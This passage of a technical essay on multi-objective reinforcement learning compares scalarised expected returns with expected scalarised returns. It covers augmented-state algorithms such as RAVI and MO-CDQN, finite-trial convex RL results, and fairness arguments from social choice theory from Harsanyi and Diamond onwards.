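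Keeping both principles also has a drawback, since no positive weights put the mining company's mixed site first. Designers often want nonlinear functions for such cases, and some cite other theorems in support. Pitis discusses one such theorem, which gives a sum of the form m(V₁) + m(V₂) + …, where V₁ and V₂ are the values for each party and m may be a power function such as the square root. SER with √x + √y has this form. Pitis points out that the sum is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem only if m is linear. With any other m, the individual values and their total cannot all be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

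### A better gamble for Alice

ESR gives up ex ante Pareto, and the loss is clearest when only one person is involved. *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson, 2021) discusses prioritarianism, the moral view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians apply an increasing, strictly concave function f to each person's well-being and add up the results. Under risk, the ex post version applies f to the well-being people end up with and then takes the expectation, which is ESR. The ex ante version applies f to each person's expected well-being, which is SER.

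In Gustafsson's Case One, the choice affects only Alice. She can have a well-being of 1 for certain or take a 50–50 gamble between 1 − δ and 1 + δ + ε, where δ and ε are positive. The gamble raises her expected well-being to 1 + ε/2. But for any strictly concave f, the loss of δ counts for more than the gain of δ + ε if ε is small enough, so the ex post view rejects the gamble.

For example, if f is the square root, δ = 0.75 and ε = 0.21, the gamble gives Alice 0.25 or 1.96 with equal probability, for an expectation of 1.105. Under ESR, its score is the average of 0.5 and 1.4, which is 0.95, so she declines it and stays at 1. Under SER, its score is √1.105, about 1.05, so she accepts it.

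The example is awkward for prioritarians because the caution benefits nobody else. Concern for the worse off was supposed to settle conflicts between people, yet here it overrides the interests of the only person affected. Gustafsson also cites Toby Ord's result that the ex post view can favor an option that lowers everyone's expectations and makes both expectations and outcomes less equal. But Adler has shown that the ex ante view violates Savage's sure-thing principle, and Gustafsson argues that it can make everyone's expectations worse over a sequence of choices.

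The designer of an ESR agent should worry about this more or less depending on what the returns measure. If Alice's return is money, turning down the gamble is ordinary risk aversion. If the square root measures what the money is worth to her, her expected utility is 1 without the gamble and 0.95 with it, so the ESR agent does what is best for her. The same defence works whenever u is a sum of separate functions, one for each objective. ESR then satisfies ex ante Pareto in terms of those functions and is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem. Prioritarians can't use this defence, because they apply f to numbers that already measure how well off Alice is. The defence also fails for min(x,y), which is not a sum of separate functions.

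Hosoya instead argues that the Pareto condition is far stronger than it looks. When a lottery affects only one person's money, the condition forces society to be exactly as cautious about it as that person is, whereas Hosoya thinks that someone acting for society should be more careful. On this view, ESR's extra caution may be a virtue. But Hosoya adds that the objection disappears when the "parties" are one person's criteria, such as the taste, salt and sugar in a dinner. Many multi-objective agents are built for problems like that. Ex ante Pareto also loses some of its moral force in these cases, because nobody is wronged when the expected score for salt gets worse. A designer who cares about each dinner separately therefore has less reason to insist on the principle.

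### Acting on past rewards

ESR also has a practical drawback, because the best action depends on the rewards already collected. Peng and colleagues give an example in which u is the product of two objectives. One policy will add (1,1) and another will add (10,0). The first policy is better if only future rewards count, with a utility of 1 against 0. But if the agent has already collected (0,10), the totals are (1,11) and (10,10), and the second policy has the higher utility, 100 against 11.

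The usual remedy, adding the running total of discounted rewards to the state, gives the agent what researchers call an augmented state. Peng and colleagues prove that this total, together with the state and the number of steps left, is all the agent needs. Write V(s, R, t) for the best expected utility from state s with rewards R already collected and t steps left out of T. When rewards depend only on the state and action, the modified Bellman equation is:

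V(s, R, 0) = u(R)

V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, R + γᵀ⁻ᵗ r(s, a), t − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The agent adds each reward to the running total R and applies u only once, at the end. It can still plan backwards from the last step, but it has to compute a value for every total it might have accumulated.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, show what happens without the running total. Their example has two steps:

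- In the starting state, any action pays (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability and leads to the same second state.
- In the second state, one action pays (4,0) and the other pays (0,4), and then the episode ends.

The utility function is min(x,y). An agent that remembers its first reward picks the action that gives the other one. It finishes with (4,4) every time, so its ESR score is 4. An agent that sees only the current state can't tell which reward it received. However it chooses, even at random, half of its episodes end in (4,4) and the other half in (8,0) or (0,8), so its score is 2.

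Under SER, by contrast, an agent can reach the maximum score without memory. If it tosses a fair coin in the second state, it averages (2,2) from each step, for a total of (4,4) and an SER score of 4, even though half of its episodes have a utility of zero. Vamplew and Foale note that augmented states can be necessary under SER too. Rodriguez-Soto's theorem about policies without memory implies that, in a finite environment, this can happen only if the agent cannot or will not randomise.

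### Rewards after deployment

Vamplew and Foale say the field had overlooked that an agent with an augmented state still needs rewards after it stops learning, because the running total of rewards is one of the inputs to its policy. An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it is learning. Once its policy is fixed, it can act on the state alone, so engineers can remove the equipment that measured the rewards.

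In a video game or an online trading system this may not be a problem, since the same software continues to supply the rewards. It is harder with robots, which researchers have trained to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids using thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers that might not be available outside the laboratory. An agent trained in simulation may have learned from internal variables that no physical sensor can read. Even with the right equipment, a fault in the reward sensors would leave the agent unable to follow its policy, although it could still observe its surroundings.

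However, the agent can choose its actions from the state alone if it always reaches a given state with the same running total. This happens in fully deterministic environments and in tasks that give a reward only on the final step.

Otherwise, Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. Unlike reward models trained on human preferences, this one can learn directly from rewards observed during training. But an agent can't simply switch to predicted rewards once it is deployed. In the two-step example, the model would learn that the first step gives an average reward of (2,2). The agent would then reach the second state with a predicted total of (2,2), which never occurred in training, and it couldn't tell whether it needed (4,0) or (0,4). Its score would fall from 4 to 2.

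Vamplew and Foale then add another route, which always ends in (3,3). An agent should ignore this route and score 4 if it can see its rewards, but take it and score 3 if it can't. They therefore recommend training the agent on predicted rewards from the beginning if its designers expect to lose the reward signal.

That advice works in their example but not in general. Suppose the second state gave (2,2) whatever the agent did. The predicted total would be (4,4), so an agent trained on predictions would expect a utility of 4 and turn down the certain (3,3). Its real totals would be (6,2) or (2,6), with a utility of only 2. By replacing a random reward with its average before applying u, the model brings back part of SER. It would be safer to train on the true rewards but hide the running total from the policy. Vamplew and Foale mention, as a direction for future research, related methods that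 give an agent extra information only during training.

### Algorithms for ESR

Even when the rewards are available, there may be far too many possible running totals to consider one by one. Peng and colleagues deal with this by rounding. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), rounds each total down to a point on a grid and then solves the modified Bellman equation for every grid point. If u is uniformly continuous, a fine enough grid guarantees a policy within any chosen distance of the best possible score. With |S| states, |A| actions, d objectives and a grid spacing of α, the running time grows in proportion to:

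|S|² · |A| · (T/α)ᵈ

This is far better than examining every possible history, but it is exponential in the number of objectives. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, the last factor is 10,000 for two objectives and ten billion for five. The method also assumes that a given action in a given state always produces the same reward, although the next state may be random.

Peng and colleagues tested RAVI on two grid-world tasks. In one, a taxi driver served between two and five queues of passengers, with each queue as an objective, and in the other, an agent collected resources while avoiding enemies. They compared RAVI with four other methods under several utility functions, and it had the highest average score in 19 of 22 comparisons. With five queues and the geometric mean as the utility function, RAVI scored 2.31 and the next best method 1.18. The other three scored zero, as any policy does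 under this function if it neglects a queue completely. With two queues and the lower of the two returns as the utility, RAVI scored 3.00, compared with 4.07 for a method that alternated between the best policy for each queue. These experiments used a coarser discretization than the guarantee requires.

Chouaki and colleagues take another approach with an algorithm called MO-CDQN. It builds on Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average future return of each action. The average is not enough for a nonlinear u, so MO-CDQN uses a neural network to estimate the probability of each possible future vector return. To choose an action, the agent adds the rewards it has already collected to each possible future return, applies u to the totals and averages the results. It then favours the actions with the highest averages.

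In tests on six tasks, MO-CDQN learned better policies than two earlier ESR algorithms, EUPG and MOCAC, or learned them sooner, although the earlier algorithms had twice as many training steps. In one task, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. MO-CDQN reached the top in fewer than 110 steps, while the others needed more than 160.

A second version trains several learners together, each with its own utility function, and lets them share experience. It scored highest on nine of ten functions. When utility was the product of three objectives, the shared version scored 24.6, the single version 10.1 and the best competing method 1.9. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since each learner could draw on all 500,000 shared steps, while the methods that trained separately had 100,000 steps for each function.

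The proof that MO-CDQN finds an optimal policy does not cover all the cases tested. It requires γK to be below 1, where γ is the discount factor and K limits how much u can change when the returns change by one unit. No finite K works for √x + √y, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. For a product of three returns that each range from 0 to 4, as in one of the test tasks, K is 16, so γ would have to be below 1/16. RAVI's guarantee is broader in this respect because it requires u to be uniformly continuous, which √x + √y is.

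MO-CDQN also needs a fixed list of possible actions, and like RAVI it requires much more computation as objectives are added. With 21 possible values for each of three objectives, the network has to estimate 9,261 probabilities for every action, and a fourth objective would raise that to 194,481.

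## The case that only long-run averages matter

The argument that only one outcome happens is weaker when a policy runs thousands of times. Practitioners most often defend SER by saying that the policy will run many times and the user cares about the average result, so the utility function should be applied to the expected return. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, give the example of a mining company that supplies several minerals and cares about the average amount of each. Mertens and colleagues add the example of a firm that edits so many videos a day on its own servers that it can judge the process by average power use, throughput and delay. They say SER assumes there is enough time for the expected returns to materialise.

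Repetition supports this defence only if results from different episodes can be pooled, as a company's stock can. Roijers and colleagues also describe a cook who has to catch fish and gather wood for an evening feast, where grilling one fish takes two pieces of wood. Suppose the cook has 20 time steps, and each step of fishing yields a fish one time in ten, while each step in the woods yields a piece of wood nine times in ten. If the cook tosses a coin to choose between only fishing and only gathering wood, the average is 1 fish and 9 pieces of wood. SER scores this as one grilled fish per evening, but the cook never has fish and wood on the same evening, so none is ever grilled. If the cook could store fish and wood from one evening to the next, the same policy would supply an average of one grilled fish per evening. The defence therefore fails for separate feasts, and for a commuter whose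 employer fines every late arrival.

### The whole run as one outcome

To test the defence, treat a run of N episodes as a single outcome. If the user cares only about the average of the N returns, the expected utility of the run is:

E[u((G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N)/N)]

The expected utility of the average return over N episodes is an ESR score that treats the whole run as one episode, so it satisfies independence for lotteries over whole runs. It equals the ordinary ESR score when N is 1. If the episodes are independent, the returns are bounded and u is continuous, it approaches the SER score as N grows, because the average of many independent draws is likely to be close to its expected value.

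Take u(x,y) = √x + √y again, and let the agent toss a fair coin in every episode to choose between A, which yields (5,0), and B, which yields (0,4). Over two episodes, the average is (5,0) with probability one quarter, (0,4) with probability one quarter and (2.5, 2) with probability one half. The expected utility is therefore:

¼ × 2.236 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 2.995 ≈ 2.557

| Episodes | New coin toss in each episode | One toss for the whole run | SER score |
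|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.118 | 2.118 | 2.995 |
| 2 | 2.557 | 2.118 | 2.995 |
| 4 | 2.835 | 2.118 | 2.995 |
| 10 | 2.953 | 2.118 | 2.995 |
| 100 | 2.992 | 2.118 | 2.995 |

If the coin is tossed again for each episode, SER is badly wrong for one episode and almost exactly right for a hundred. The error can change the decision. The mining company's mixed site always yields (2,2), which has a utility of 2.828, so it is better than the coin for runs of up to three episodes and worse for longer ones, but SER ranks the coin higher even for a single episode.

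This also explains why a user with these preferences can accept the reversal from the running example without violating independence. The user prefers A to B, but over a long run prefers tossing a coin between B and C in each episode to tossing between A and C, where C yields (5,0), the same as A. Most runs that mix B and C contain some episodes of each, so the user gets both goods. Independence concerns a different mixture, in which a single toss decides whether the whole run is B or C. That mixture is worth 2.118, less than the 2.236 from a single toss between A and C, as the axiom requires.

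The length of the run matters only if the user averages over all of it. A company that settles accounts with its customers every four episodes and cares about each settlement separately gets 2.835 per settlement, however many years it stays in business.

### One coin for the whole deployment

Now suppose the agent tosses the coin once, at the start, and follows the result in every episode. The probabilities in each episode are unchanged, so its expected return is still (2.5, 2) and the SER score is still 2.995. But the average over the run is now either (5, 0) or (0, 4), so the true value stays at 2.118 for every N.

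The repeated-execution defence therefore applies to randomness that is independent from one episode to the next, but not to risks that all the episodes share or to a policy that runs only once. SER does not distinguish these cases because it uses only the expected return, which does not reflect how results in different episodes are related.

Between these extremes, the number of independent draws matters more than the number of episodes. If the agent tosses the coin again after every 50 episodes, a run of 100 episodes is worth 2.557, the same as two independent episodes. Similarly, if the returns of any two episodes have a correlation of 0.2, the average over a thousand episodes varies about as much as the average of five independent ones.

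If the agent controls the coin, it can fix the problem by tossing more often or by not tossing at all. An agent that alternates between A and B gets an average of exactly (2.5, 2) after two episodes, for a utility of 2.995. Over nine episodes, five of A and four of B give a utility of 3, the highest that any mixture of the two can reach. The defence therefore supports varying the choice across episodes, which the agent can do more precisely without chance.

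Shared risks in the environment are harder to remove. Suppose the mining company finds a new deposit that holds only one mineral. It is equally likely to yield 5 units a day of the first mineral or 4 units a day of the second, and the company must commit its equipment before it finds out which. Under SER, the deposit scores 2.995 and ranks above the mixed site, but it is worth only 2.118 because the company digs up the same mineral every day. If the company could move its equipment after the first day, the risk would matter much less.

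### Few trials against infinitely many

Researchers have studied the same gap in convex reinforcement learning, where the objective is a nonlinear function of how often the agent visits each state. When rewards depend only on states and actions, expected returns follow from the expected visit frequencies, so SER is a special case. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual objective applies the function to expected frequencies, which amounts to assuming infinitely many episodes. They propose applying the function to the agent's actual frequencies over n episodes and then taking the expectation. With one episode this has the form of ESR, and with n episodes it has the form of the calculation above.

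Mutti and colleagues prove a limit on how much a designer can lose by choosing the best policy for infinitely many trials when only n will take place. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most:

4LT√(2S log(4T/δ)/n)

Here T is the length of an episode, S is the number of states, and L limits how fast the objective can change as the frequencies change. The theorem assumes independent episodes and a finite L, which rules out the square root near zero. With 10 states, 10 steps per episode, L = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound falls below 2, the largest possible loss, only after about 53,000 episodes. The theorem shows that the loss eventually disappears, but the bound is too loose to help much in deciding whether 50 episodes are enough.

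The experiments are more informative about small numbers of trials. Mutti and colleagues compared the best single-trial policy with the best infinite-trials policy on three small tasks, scoring each policy on single episodes over 1,000 runs. In one task, the agent had six steps to visit three states as evenly as possible. Under the single-trial policy, the agent's actions depended on which states it had already visited, and it visited them evenly every time. Under the infinite-trials policy, it acted at random in each state, so some episodes were uneven. The single-trial policy also did better on the other two tasks, which were imitating an expert and choosing between risky and safe investments.

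*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) proves a lower bound on the gap. If the cost is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number c, then for a fixed policy the infinite-trials objective understates the expected cost over K independent trials by at least c/(2K) times the total variance of the visit frequencies in one trial. The same reasoning, applied to the concave utility in the running example, implies that SER overstates the value of N separate tosses by at least 0.13/N. The true error is 0.88 for one episode and 0.04 for ten.

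The number of trials can matter when an objective includes a limit. Mutti and colleagues list linearly constrained tasks among those where it makes no difference. That is right if the limit applies to the expected total, but a user may want each deployment to respect it. In the earlier example, the best policy under SER mixed (3,−1) with (0,2) and broke the limit in two-thirds of its episodes. Even in very long runs, about half of all deployments finish slightly below the limit, because the expected average lies exactly on it. More episodes don't solve this, since the utility function jumps at the limit, but a safety margin does. Choosing (3,−1) with probability 0.6 instead of two-thirds changes the average from (2, 0) to (1.8, 0.2), and the chance of breaking the limit then shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

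The best policy for a few trials also depends on whether the episodes can influence one another. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if episodes happen one after another, or in parallel with full communication, some deterministic policy that uses the history is optimal. If they happen in parallel without communication, the optimal policy generally has to randomise. For example, two machines that communicate can take one each of A and B and get 2.995. Two machines that run the same policy without communicating can toss separate coins and get 2.557, which is more than the 2.236 they would get if both chose A.

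Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best such policy for a single trial is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) address this by planning during the episode. Their agent keeps a record of its visits so far and simulates possible futures before each action. It outperformed the methods they compared it with.

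The infinite-trials objective is easier to optimise and remains in use. For instance, *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives guarantees for the utility of a policy mixture's expected visit frequencies. An engineer who draws one policy from such a mixture and installs it permanently can lose the guaranteed utility, because one draw, like a single coin toss, need not match the average.

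### A single long run

A policy's results can average out within a single run. For example, a traffic controller that runs for years without a break may go through enough separate rush hours for this to happen. Santos and colleagues work out when one run is enough for objectives that depend on the long-run share of time spent in each state.

Whether one infinitely long run gives the same value as infinitely many depends on whether early luck can have a permanent effect. In a unichain problem, an agent that follows any fixed deterministic policy eventually ends up in the same group of states, which it keeps revisiting. The effect of early luck fades, and the two values are equal if the objective is bounded and continuous. In a multichain problem, some policies can lead the agent into either of two groups of states that it can't leave, so the two values can differ.

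Their example of a multichain problem resembles the single coin toss. The agent starts in one state, moves to one of two others and stays there forever. The cost to be minimised is the sum of the squared shares of time spent in each state. If the agent chooses with a fair coin, the expected shares are one half each, which gives a cost of 0.5. But in any actual run the agent spends all its time in one state, which gives a cost of 1. With K separate runs the expected cost is 0.5 + 0.5/K, so adding runs lowers it but making each run longer does not.

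When Santos and colleagues gave the agent a small chance of moving from any state to any other, the gap disappeared for long-run averages but remained for discounted returns, which give early steps most of the weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight, so a later escape has little effect on the return. Undiscounted averages have a similar problem in practice. If the agent escapes about once in a million steps, a deployment of ten thousand steps will usually end before the agent escapes.

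### Which uses qualify

The defence that only long-run averages matter mostly fits traffic control. Roijers and colleagues describe a controller that has to keep delays short and throughput high. The cars are different each day, and an operator who answers for monthly averages can let good days offset bad ones. Their survey also discusses whether to build a train line that would spoil a beautiful view. A city makes that decision only once, so it can't average the result over repeated decisions.

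A fleet of robots can collect many results at once, but there may be fewer independent draws than robots. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) studies agents that work in independent copies of an environment and gives each agent its own policy. Delivery robots in different cities come close to this if their problems are mainly local, such as a blocked pavement. But if a software fault stops all of them, a thousand robots count as one draw for that risk. The same is true if the operator tosses one coin to choose the whole fleet's policy.

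The long-run average is the wrong measure for treating one patient, and Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a doctor who chose medicines at random. A hospital can reasonably average its spending or its use of beds over thousands of cases. But if a new drug has an unknown side effect that harms everyone who takes it, treating more patients does not spread the risk.

Mutti and colleagues put trading strategies and robots trained in simulation in the same group. The designer may have tested the policy in millions of simulated episodes, but it will run only once or a few times in the market or the physical world. Irreversible events also belong in this group, even in systems that run every day. Hayes and colleagues reject any dam policy that might empty the whole reservoir onto the town below, however good its other results are. In all these cases, someone who still wants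 to use SER needs a different reason, such as fairness between the objectives.

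## The case from fairness between the objectives

Suppose each objective stands for a person, and its return measures how well things go for that person. A policy's value under SER then depends only on what each person can expect from it. If people have a claim to a fair chance as well as a fair result, that is a reason to use SER even for a policy that runs only once.

### One treat and two children

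Diamond raised the point in 1967, in a two-page comment on Harsanyi's theorem. In his example, as Epstein and Segal describe it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people, Ann and Bob. It can give the good to Ann or toss a coin. If the government doesn't mind which of them gets the good, independence requires it to be indifferent between giving it to Ann and tossing the coin, since the coin only moves half the probability from Ann to Bob. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Bob a chance.

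Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replaces the government with a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it directly to either. Suppose the treat is worth 1 to the child who gets it, and let u(x,y) = √x + √y. Giving it directly to either child scores 1 under both SER and ESR. Tossing a coin gives each child an expected return of one half, which scores 1.41 under SER. Under ESR the coin toss still scores 1, so only SER ranks it higher, as the mother does.

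The running example has the same structure with unequal prizes. Option A gives Ann 5 and option B gives Bob 4. An ESR agent chooses A every time it faces the choice, while an SER agent randomises. A mother who hands out treats every week can alternate between her children instead of tossing a coin, so Diamond's argument matters most when the choice comes up once.

People do use lotteries this way, for instance to decide who has to go to war, and Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, cite several experiments in which people cared about each other's chances. Epstein and Segal mention a trial after a shipwreck in 1841. A seaman named Holmes had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge said that the crew should have drawn lots. A lottery also leaves less room for corruption and prejudice, and it spares officials from "playing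 God" when lives are at stake. These advantages don't depend on chances having value in themselves. A company could program an ESR agent to break ties at random just to prevent its staff from rigging the result.

### Two kinds of prioritarianism

SER and ESR correspond to the ex ante and ex post versions of prioritarianism, the view behind Gustafsson's example of Alice's gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines them as follows, where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave and wᵢ is the well-being of person i:

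Ex ante prioritarianism: g(E[w₁]) + g(E[w₂]) + …

Ex post prioritarianism: E[g(w₁) + g(w₂) + …]

These formulas match SER and ESR exactly if the returns are levels of well-being and u is the sum of the g's. But prioritarians care about how well a person's whole life goes, which an agent's returns rarely measure. For example, a taxi that evens out its passengers' waiting times over one shift may give no priority to people whose lives are going badly.

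The match also depends on the form of u. Many fairness researchers multiply the returns together instead of adding concave functions of them. Under SER, when the expected returns are positive, the product xy ranks them in the same order as log x + log y, so the agent is an ex ante prioritarian. Under ESR, the two functions can rank lotteries differently, and an agent that maximises the expected product is not an ex post prioritarian.

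Ex ante prioritarianism violates state dominance, a condition even weaker than expected utility theory. State dominance requires an agent to prefer one option to another if it leads to a better outcome however chance turns out. In the encyclopedia's example, a coin toss will give one of two people, Carlie and Dave, 80 and the other 20. Suppose the alternative is 49 each for certain. If outcomes are scored by summing square roots, (49,49) scores 14, while (80,20) and (20,80) both score 13.4, so the certain option turns out better whichever way the coin lands. But the toss gives each person an expectation of 50, so SER scores it at 14.1 and chooses it.

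This choice is strange for a rule meant to promote fairness, because the agent passes up guaranteed equality for a gamble that is certain to leave one person with four times as much as the other. Under ESR, the agent chooses 49 each, but this violates ex ante Pareto because the gamble gives both Carlie and Dave higher expected well-being. No prioritarian rule can avoid both problems if a gamble is better for a person whenever it raises that person's expected well-being.

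### Three lotteries for two people

SER has another gap, which a comparison of three lotteries brings out. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, takes the comparison from earlier work by the philosopher John Broome and others. With a prize of 4, and again with u(x,y) = √x + √y, the scores are:

| Lottery | SER score | ESR score |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism: (4,0) for certain | 2 | 2 |
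| Fair draw: a coin between (4,0) and (0,4) | 2.83 | 2 |
| Shared luck: a coin between (4,4) and (0,0) | 2.83 | 2 |

Fleurbaey reports that the intuitive ranking puts favouritism last, the fair draw second and shared luck first. The fair draw gives Bob a chance that he doesn't have under favouritism. Shared luck gives both people the same chances as the fair draw, but without the inequality afterwards.

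SER scores favouritism and the fair draw differently, but it scores the fair draw and shared luck equally because both have an average of (2,2). The SER score doesn't depend on whether Ann and Bob have bad luck at the same time. ESR with this u gives all three the same score. The expected value of √x + √y is the expected value of √x plus the expected value of √y, so it depends only on each person's own probabilities, not on how their outcomes are linked.

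An ESR agent can take shared luck into account if it has a different u. Fleurbaey favours the equal-equivalent, which is the amount that would make an outcome just as good if everyone had it. With square roots, the equal-equivalent of (x,y) is ((√x + √y)/2)². For (4,0) it is 1, since (1,1) and (4,0) both have a square-root score of 2. This function ranks certain outcomes in the same order as √x + √y, so SER's ranking stays the same, but ESR's changes:

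| Lottery | SER, equal-equivalent | ESR, equal-equivalent | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair draw | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Shared luck | 2 | 2 | 2 |

ESR now prefers shared luck. It still can't prefer the fair draw to favouritism under any u that treats Ann and Bob alike, because both of those lotteries always leave one of them with 4 and the other with nothing.

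The last column averages the SER and ESR scores, as the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath and colleagues proposed in 1997, and gives the intuitive ranking. But the average violates both independence and ex ante Pareto. It violates independence because it scores the fair draw above both of its possible outcomes. It violates ex ante Pareto if, for example, the prize in the fair draw is raised to 4.4. Each person then expects 2.2 from the fair draw and only 2 from shared luck, but the fair draw scores 1.65 and ranks below shared luck. Broome suggested counting unfairness as part of the outcome instead, which the next section discusses.

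Not everyone would put shared luck at the top. Let 0 stand for death, so that favouritism means one certain death and shared luck means an even chance of two. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney noted that many people would rather have one certain death, a preference known as catastrophe avoidance. Keeney also described a preference for spreading risk equally, so that an independent one-half risk for each person is better than certain death for one of them. Fleurbaey shows why an agent that maximises expected utility cannot have both preferences if it looks only at the number of deaths. Let v(0), v(1) and v(2) be the values of no deaths, one death and two deaths. Spreading the risk is better only if

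¼v(0) + ½v(1) + ¼v(2) > v(1),

which means that v(0) + v(2) is greater than 2v(1). Catastrophe avoidance requires it to be less than 2v(1).

SER gives a higher score to spreading the risk, but the score doesn't depend on whether the deaths coincide. The same is true for an electricity company with one objective per district. If each district's expected hours of power are the same under both plans, SER gives the same score to a plan that blacks out the districts in turn and a plan that risks blacking out the whole city at once. Someone might prefer either plan, but SER cannot represent that preference.

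### What fairness rules out

Fudenberg and Levine show that these gaps are not limited to square roots. They consider lotteries in which one fair coin flip determines how much money two people, "me" and "you", receive.

Their condition for ex ante fairness is weak, requiring only some sacrifice that I would not make for you under certainty, but would make on tails if you were going to do much worse on heads. An SER agent with u = √m + √y, where m is my amount and y is yours, satisfies this. It is indifferent between (9,1) and (4,4), which both score 4. Now suppose heads gives (16,0), and the agent chooses what happens on tails. With (9,1) the average is (12.5, 0.5), which scores 4.24. With (4,4) the average is (10,2), which scores 4.58. The agent therefore strictly prefers to give up 5 of my money on tails so that you get 3 more.

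Independence rules this out because it requires that the choice on tails not depend on what happens on heads. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that five leading economic models of social preference leave out ex ante fairness when economists extend them to lotteries by taking expected utility. They also point out that √m + √y might represent altruism rather than fairness. We can distinguish the two by observing choices between lotteries, but not by observing choices between certain outcomes.

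Their other result concerns ex post fairness. Call preferences ex post fair if, for at least one pair of lotteries like shared luck and the fair draw, they favour the lottery in which we do well or badly together. Fudenberg and Levine prove that no transitive preferences can be ex post fair and also satisfy two further conditions:

- Correlation invariance: if I prefer one gamble for myself to another, I still do when your heads and tails results change places.
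- State independence: swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" on a whole lottery makes no difference.

Suppose you get 0 on heads and 4 on tails. If I care about ex post fairness, I would rather get 0 on heads and 4 on tails, as you do, than the reverse. Now swap your results, so that you get 4 on heads and 0 on tails. By correlation invariance, I still prefer 0 on heads and 4 on tails, so I am now choosing opposite luck over shared luck. Since it doesn't matter which side of the coin is called heads, I prefer shared luck to opposite luck and also opposite luck to shared luck, which is a contradiction.

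SER satisfies correlation invariance whenever u increases with my return, because my expected return and yours don't depend on how our returns are correlated. It therefore can't be ex post fair, whatever the shape of u. To get both kinds of fairness, Fudenberg and Levine take a weighted average of an SER score and an ESR score, as in the last column of the table above. They use a utility function from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which subtracts a penalty when I have less than you and a smaller one when I have more. Any positive weight on the ESR score is enough for ex post fairness. But I then no longer have a fixed preference between my own gambles, because whether I want one may depend on how you fare in each case.

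### A quadratic function

Ex ante fairness by itself leaves the choice of u wide open. Epstein and Segal narrow it down with five axioms. They assume that each person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, that society's preferences are continuous, and that a lottery is better for society if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The other two axioms replace independence:

- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between lotteries p and q, it is also indifferent between a mixture of them and the mixture with the probabilities swapped, such as one-third p and two-thirds q against two-thirds p and one-third q.
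- Randomisation preference: if society is indifferent between p and q, but one person strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q, then a fair coin between p and q is better than either.

Epstein and Segal prove that all five hold if and only if society maximises a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. Strict quasi-concavity means that the midpoint between two equally good combinations of expected utilities is better than both. The result is a form of SER in which u is quadratic, or ranks expected utilities in the same order as a quadratic function. If two people have positive expected utilities x and y and society treats them alike, one family of such functions is:

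W(x,y) = λ(x² + y²) + 2xy, with 0 ≤ λ < 1

At λ = 0, W ranks expectations by their product. As λ approaches 1, W approaches (x + y)², which ranks them by their sum, as Harsanyi wanted. In between, W rewards a high average and penalises inequality. It ranks expectations in the same order as

μ² − Kσ², with K = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ),

where μ is the average of x and y, and σ² is the variance between the two people.

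The function √x + √y violates mixture symmetry. It gives (16,0) and (4,4) the same score, but under SER a three-quarters chance of (16,0) with a one-quarter chance of (4,4) scores 4.61, and the reverse mixture scores 4.38. The product satisfies mixture symmetry for two people. For example, (8,1) and (2,4) both have a product of 8, and a three-quarters chance of either one with a one-quarter chance of the other scores 11.4. With three people, the product violates mixture symmetry. The products of (4,1,1) and (1,2,2) are both 4, but the same uneven mixture scores 5.08 when (4,1,1) is more likely and 5.36 when (1,2,2) is.

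Epstein and Segal defend mixture symmetry by arguing that indifference between p and q means the claims on each side balance. If society gave one side better odds, it would contradict that judgment. This argument seems reasonable when p and q are mirror images, like a treat for Ann and a treat for Bob. It is less obvious for (16,0) and (4,4), where the first outcome heavily favours Ann and the second treats both alike. A designer who accepts Diamond's example can reasonably reject mixture symmetry and keep the square roots.

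### Replies to Diamond

Mongin (1994) records in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Amartya Sen developed Diamond's criticism in 1970 and Harsanyi answered it in 1975. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) argues that the axioms of rational choice are inescapable for policy decisions, in line with his demand for higher standards from people who act for others. But officials' duty to be careful with other people's lives doesn't show that they must follow the independence axiom. Diamond objects that the axiom leaves out fairness, a consideration that arises precisely because the decision affects several people.

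Harsanyi also questioned whether artificial lotteries add anything. Chance already decides who is born with which talents, and he asked why "a bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than nature's. He imagined a government that could use genetic engineering to redistribute everyone's genes at random, which most people would not see as a moral gain. Sen replied that the example is worse for Harsanyi, whose own theory implies indifference to the reshuffle.

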